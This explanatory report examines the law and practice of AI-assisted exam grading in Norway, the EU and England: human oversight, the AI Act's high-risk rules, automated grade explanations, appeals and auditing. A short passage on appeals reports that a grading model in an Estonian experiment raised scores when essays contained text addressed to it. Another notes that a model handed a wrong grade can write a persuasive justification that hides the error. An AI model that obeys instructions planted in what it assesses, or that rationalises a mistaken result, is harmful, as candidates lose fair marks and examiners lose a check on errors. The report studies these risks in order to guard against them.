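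The ruling concerned credit. The gap in protection is smaller for examinations, because an examination body usually chooses the marking guide, supervises its contractor and can demand information from it. But the same reasoning could also apply where software proposes a score and a person routinely confirms it, because the person's signature is then like the lender's formal decision, and the software's score determines the result.

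A token reading would therefore probably not be enough. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and the Norwegian committee's demand for a real assessment is much the same. An examination body would need evidence that its readers did more than approve scores. A 1,500-word essay takes six minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If the records show that a reader approved 200 such essays at an average of 40 seconds each without changing any scores, the body would struggle to argue that a person had assessed them.

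Averaging a machine's score with a blind human score is easier to defend, because a person has judged the answer independently, but the machine's score can still decide the result in some cases. Suppose the pass mark is 3.5, the human gives a 4 and the machine gives a 2.5. If the gap is within the discrepancy threshold, the candidate gets 3.25 and fails, although the only person who read the essay thought it should pass. The decision isn't based solely on automated processing in the ordinary sense, but the candidate has good reason to ask for another human reading. An examination body could avoid the problem by sending every such case to a second person, whatever the size of the gap.

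### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. It allows them, but their developers and users must meet extensive requirements, including on data quality, documentation, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stay alert to automation bias.

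This kind of oversight does not require a person to read every answer. A trained team that monitored an essay-scoring system, investigated warnings and could overrule its scores might satisfy the Act, even if no person read most candidates' essays. The Act regulates how carefully an examining body uses automated scoring, but any requirement for a human reader would have to come from other laws or the body's own rules.

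A system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. Malthe-Sørenssen-utvalget gives as examples an AI system that helps an examiner prepare for a decision and one that looks for patterns in the examiner's own grading. The committee thinks the exemption could also cover AI that only supports a decision the examiner actually makes.

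Whether a suggested score qualifies for the exemption depends partly on how readers respond to it. If readers move their scores towards the machine's, as the experiments on anchoring suggest, then showing them the machine's score influences the outcome, even if they believe the decision is their own. A body that wanted to rely on the exemption could compare the scores of readers who see the suggestion with those of readers who don't. The exemption fits somewhat better when software only flags a finished human score for review, because the flag can change the result only after another person has read the essay.

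The table gives a probable reading of the three sets of rules for different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Norway's universities act | Article 22 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person grades, then software flags anomalies for another person | Probably allowed | Does not apply | The exemption may apply |
| A person and software score separately, and the body averages the scores | Doubtful, because software supplies half the grade | Probably does not apply | High-risk |
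| A person studies the answer and a suggested score, then decides | Allowed if the assessment is real | Does not apply if the assessment is real | Exempt only if the suggestion has no material influence |
| A person approves the software's score without reading the answer | Not allowed | Probably applies | High-risk |
| Software alone decides | Not allowed | Applies; needs a legal basis and safeguards | High-risk |

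The duties for high-risk education systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until the necessary standards and guidance were ready. The European Parliament endorsed amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted them on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's notice to clients. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), also from a law firm, reports that the amendments were in force by the end of July and that the duties now start on 2 December 2027. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* lists education among the fields to which this date applies.

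Article 22 already applies, so the delay doesn't leave candidates without protection against automated decisions.

Norway is not an EU member and has to bring the AI Act into its own law. Early in 2026 it was still unclear when this would happen, according to *KI-forordningen kort fortalt*, a guide from the country's higher-education directorate (Tranvik, Gaustad and colleagues, 2026).

### What a candidate can be told

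Norwegian students can ask for an explanation of a grade and must receive it within two weeks. The explanation must cover the general principles behind the grading and the assessment of that student's work, and its main purpose is to help the student decide whether to appeal. The AI Act also includes a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in certain decisions, but a candidate who learns that software supplied half the score still doesn't know what was wrong with the essay.

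An LLM can easily produce a more detailed explanation than a busy examiner. The University of Agder tested this with a closed version of GPT-4. The model received the answer, the examination question and the marking guide, then drafted an explanation for the examiner to revise. Malthe-Sørenssen-utvalget reports that no examiner in the first tests spent more time than usual and several spent less. The examiners found the drafts relevant and usable but had to edit them, and the feedback on students' critical reflections was weak. Clearer marking guides led to better drafts.

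In the next phase, the university also gave the model the grade. This makes the explanation more likely to match the grade, but it could also conceal a mistake. If an examiner overlooks the last page of an essay and gives it a D instead of a B, the model can write a persuasive account of why the essay deserved a D, and the student may decide not to appeal. Without the grade, the model might describe a good essay, and the mismatch would alert the examiner. Withholding the grade until the model has written a first draft would therefore provide a modest check on the grading.

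The committee recognised that a model's reasons may differ from the examiner's, but it didn't think this necessarily mattered, because somebody else handles the appeal. That is persuasive if the student only wants to know how a new examiner is likely to see the essay, but less so if they want to find out whether the first examiner made a mistake. The committee also worried that examiners who leave the explanation to AI may feel less responsible for it, which could affect the quality of their grading.

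The universities act does not currently allow fully automated explanations. Its drafters assumed that the examiner who set the grade would write the reasons. The committee believes an automated explanation would probably also count as a decision under Article 22, because a misleading one could stop a student from appealing. If it did count, the student could demand an explanation from a person.

The final report is nevertheless more favourable to automated explanations than to AI grading, although it calls for more research and changes to the law. Norway's national student organisation called this a double standard, according to a headline in Forskerforum. The committee can reply that a grade has greater consequences. But if the objection to AI grading is that nobody can verify its reasoning, it also applies to an explanation a student uses to decide whether to appeal.

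### Who reads the answer again

An appeal against a machine's score needs a human reader, because running the same model again would usually repeat the original mistake. In the tests at three British universities, repeated marks from the same model were almost identical. Even a different model could make the same mistake.

Article 22 also gives candidates the right to express their view, which an LLM may not handle well. A person can decide whether an objection has merit, but an LLM that receives the objection along with the essay may respond to persuasive wording. The model in the Estonian experiment similarly raised its scores when essays contained text addressed to it. A body that used AI to sort appeals would have to test for this.

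Appeals also can't replace checks during marking. If 100,000 candidates sit an examination that software scores alone and 5% appeal, people read 5,000 answers. That takes little work, but it helps only candidates who suspect a mistake, have access to their work and know how to complain. A candidate who expected a low score may accept one that is too low. In Massachusetts, school staff found the scoring fault because they looked at the essays before the results were final. No third-grader could reasonably have been expected to find it.

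### Academic judgement in England and Wales

Universities in England and Wales have unusual protection when students dispute their marks. The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints, from considering a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement. Courts also decline to say what mark a piece of work deserves. AI marking could weaken this protection, as Jim Dickinson argues in *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), on the higher-education policy website Wonkhe.

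The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where "the opinion of an academic expert is essential". A student can't ask the OIA to replace the expert's opinion with its own, but can dispute whether an expert formed an opinion at all. Dickinson therefore treats who or what decided a mark as a question of fact, which the OIA can investigate.

A case the OIA published in July 2025 suggests how such a dispute might go. An MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the university denied it. The OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to the result of an AI-detection tool. If AI were an official part of the process, the marker could not settle the matter by denying its use, and the university would have to show what the marker had read and decided.

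As Wonkhe points out, AI saves academics time only if they don't do the thinking themselves, but the mark is then hard to defend as their judgement.

Universities have long used machines to score multiple-choice examinations. Those results still reflect academic judgement, because an expert wrote the questions and a key that determines how the machine will treat every possible answer. Universities could argue that the same is true of essays scored by an LLM, since academics exercise expertise when they choose the model, write its marking guide and test it on hundreds of essays. But where the work calls for interpretation, these academics have not decided in advance how the LLM will treat an unexpected argument, which is where a student most needs an expert to look.

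Dickinson is a commentator, and the OIA's case concerned feedback, not an AI-generated mark, so this remains a prediction. The risk also depends on how the university uses the software. If an academic marks the work blind and software only flags large gaps for another academic, the final mark is still an expert's judgement. If the university averages the academic's mark with the software's, a student could argue that the protection does not extend to the half that software supplied.

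### Whether candidates would accept it

Dickinson, writing for Wonkhe, reports that students tend to be "vehemently opposed" when asked whether academics should use AI in marking. He gives no figures and places little weight on such answers, because the questions seldom specify what kind of marking is involved, whether a person takes part or what else the university could do with the money. A student who rejects "AI marking" may be thinking of software that marks alone, and might welcome a second reading by software in addition to the usual human one.

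A more useful survey would ask candidates to choose between specific alternatives, such as a single human reader, a human reader whose score is checked by software, and an average of one human and one automated score. It could also tell half of them how often human readers disagree. If this changed their answers, their preference for people would rest partly on an overestimate of human reliability. If it didn't, they might value having a person read their work.

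In 2020, the pandemic forced England to cancel its A-level examinations, and Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. The model lowered nearly 40% of them. Students protested when the results came out in August, and within days the government and Ofqual let them keep their teachers' grades unless the model's were higher. The model had relied heavily on schools' past results, so a strong student at a weak school could get a lower grade because of how earlier students had performed. Because the model did not assess any student's work, the episode is poor evidence about essay scoring, but it shows how quickly an official result can lose its authority when candidates believe that nobody has judged their own work.

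Trust is also an unreliable guide to whether a safeguard works. The Greek teachers thought an algorithm less fair than a colleague, yet they corrected less of its harsh mistake than of a colleague's. Candidates may feel reassured that a person signs every result without knowing how little time that person has. This can also be unfair to the signatory, who may be blamed for errors that nobody could have caught in the time available. The examination body should remain responsible for the result, because it chose the software, the workload and the procedure.

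### Auditing a machine and auditing a person

The Norwegian committee's main objection is that people can't verify an AI system's assessments, but in some ways a machine is much easier to examine than a person. An examination body can keep the exact version of the model, the instructions, the essay and the score, and repeat the scoring a year later. It can also change one feature of an essay and leave everything else the same.

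If a candidate complains that the software penalised dialect in a history answer, the examining body can rewrite the answer in standard English without changing its content and have the software score both versions several times. If the original averages 11 out of 20 and the rewritten version 14, the candidate has strong evidence for the complaint. This test can't be run on the examiner who marked the original, who will remember it, and a new examiner may have different habits.

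Schauber sees a related advantage in having a single AI system read every script alongside several human examiners. Comparing the examiners' marks with the AI's could show that one examiner is harsher than the others, or that the marking guide is unclear. He thinks AI already handles answers of up to 500 words quite well if the marking guide is good. He would start by using it to give examiners feedback, and would have an answer checked again if the AI and the examiner disagreed about whether it should fail.

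These advantages depend on good records and access to the original model. If a supplier retires the model or changes it without notice, the body can't repeat the original scoring. The body also has to be willing to look for faults, even though finding one in a consistent machine could force it to reconsider every result.

Repeatable tests also can't always explain why a particular essay received its mark, which is what candidates usually ask. They can show that dialect lowers the machine's scores by three points, but not why it gave an essay 11 when no single change to the essay affects the score much. A human examiner's explanation of an 11 may be incomplete, but another examiner can check it against the essay and the marking guide and overturn the mark. An automated reader's marks could be reviewed in the same way if the examining body employs people able to do it.
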